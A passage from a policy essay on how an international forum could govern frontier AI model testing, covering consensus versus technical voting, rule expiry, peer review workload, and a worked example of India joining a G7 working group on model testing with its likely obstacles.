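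Under consensus, a member that prefers an outdated rule can keep it in force by blocking its replacement. If the rule comes up for review after two years and expires unless everyone renews it, that member can no longer rely on delay. But an expiry date also helps a government that wants no rule, because it can refuse to renew. Members could agree in advance that the technical experts' latest version will apply until ministers approve another. They could also hold a review whenever models cross a capability threshold, as the leaders who signed the September statement suggested.

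Peer review would help members find out who was following the rules, but it takes skilled people away from other work. A forum of 12 that reviewed every member once in three years would need four reviews a year, or 20 assignments with five experts on each review. Few governments have many people who can judge a frontier model test. A forum could share reviewers or concentrate reviews on members with advanced developers.

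Voting could save the most time if members limited it to technical matters. Suppose each of 12 members independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting a revised test. The test would have about a 7 per cent chance of being adopted if all 12 had to accept it, and about a 93 per cent chance if eight votes were enough.

Members would have to decide beforehand what counts as technical. Replacing a test question that has leaked onto the internet clearly counts, but lowering a threshold so that a particular company must delay its model does not, even if only one number changes. Ministers could keep their veto over new duties and let experts vote on how to measure compliance with existing ones. A government that lost a vote could decline to use the new test, but it would have to explain why in public.

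### Example: India joins a G7 working group on model testing

Suppose the G7 created a working group on model testing and wanted India in it. India would take part as an equal without joining the G7. The group would have nine participants, counting the EU. Each would have one vote on technical questions, and six votes would be enough to change a test.

1. **Proposal.** A member such as Japan or Canada circulates a short mandate covering test methods and incident categories. Each government would still decide for itself whether a company may release a model.
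2. **Private consultations.** Officials ask each G7 government and the EU whether it would accept India. India does not apply publicly yet, so a refusal would cause less embarrassment.
3. **Conditions.** India names the institute that would take part, shows that it can protect confidential results, and asks its leading developers to report under the Hiroshima framework.
4. **Trial.** India's institute and three others run the same test on the same open-weight model. If India's scores differ from the rest, the teams compare translations and settings before judging anyone's skill.
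5. **Decision.** G7 digital ministers admit India by consensus and announce it in their statement. India would have a say in the group's work from then on.
6. **Review.** After two years, the participants examine what India has contributed. Its place continues unless all the others agree to end it, so a single government could not remove it over a bilateral dispute.

India could meet most of these conditions without much change. InfoCom lists India among the countries whose safety institutes OpenAI wants to involve, and four Indian developers made commitments at the New Delhi summit. These companies aren't at the frontier, so promising to test advanced models would require little of them for now. India would also commit staff to joint exercises, report serious incidents quickly, and help test models in Indian languages.

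In return, India would help write the tests instead of adopting them afterwards. Its experts would learn the methods that other institutes use, and its government would receive warnings about dangerous failures. The United States would control access to advanced models, so India would not automatically get the access that Prime Minister Modi requested at Evian. As part of the bargain, however, India could ask for its defenders to try out a restricted model before release.

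The group could share general methods and incident reports with all nine participants, and restrict the most sensitive questions about weapons or cyberattacks to named experts who needed them. G7 officials may be cautious about India at first because it also works with Russia and China in BRICS. But if they withheld almost everything useful, India would reasonably conclude that it had joined in name only.

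The process could fail well before that point. Any G7 government could block India during the private consultations, as Italy blocked India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime for a year. South Korea, which is also outside the G7, could object that it has stronger AI companies and already belongs to the institutes' network, so the G7 would need to explain why India came first. The G7 could avoid part of this problem by publishing the conditions and inviting both countries.

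The United States might prefer to deal with India directly, through Pax Silica. India might also decide that a place in a working group is too little for a country of its size if it is still excluded from the leaders' meetings.

Even after India joined, the next host could neglect the group, since the G7 has no staff to keep it going. The United States is due to host in 2027 under the usual rotation, so the plan would need American support from the start. Admitting India to the existing network of safety institutes might be simpler. The network already runs joint tests, and its members wouldn't have to create another group to do the same work.
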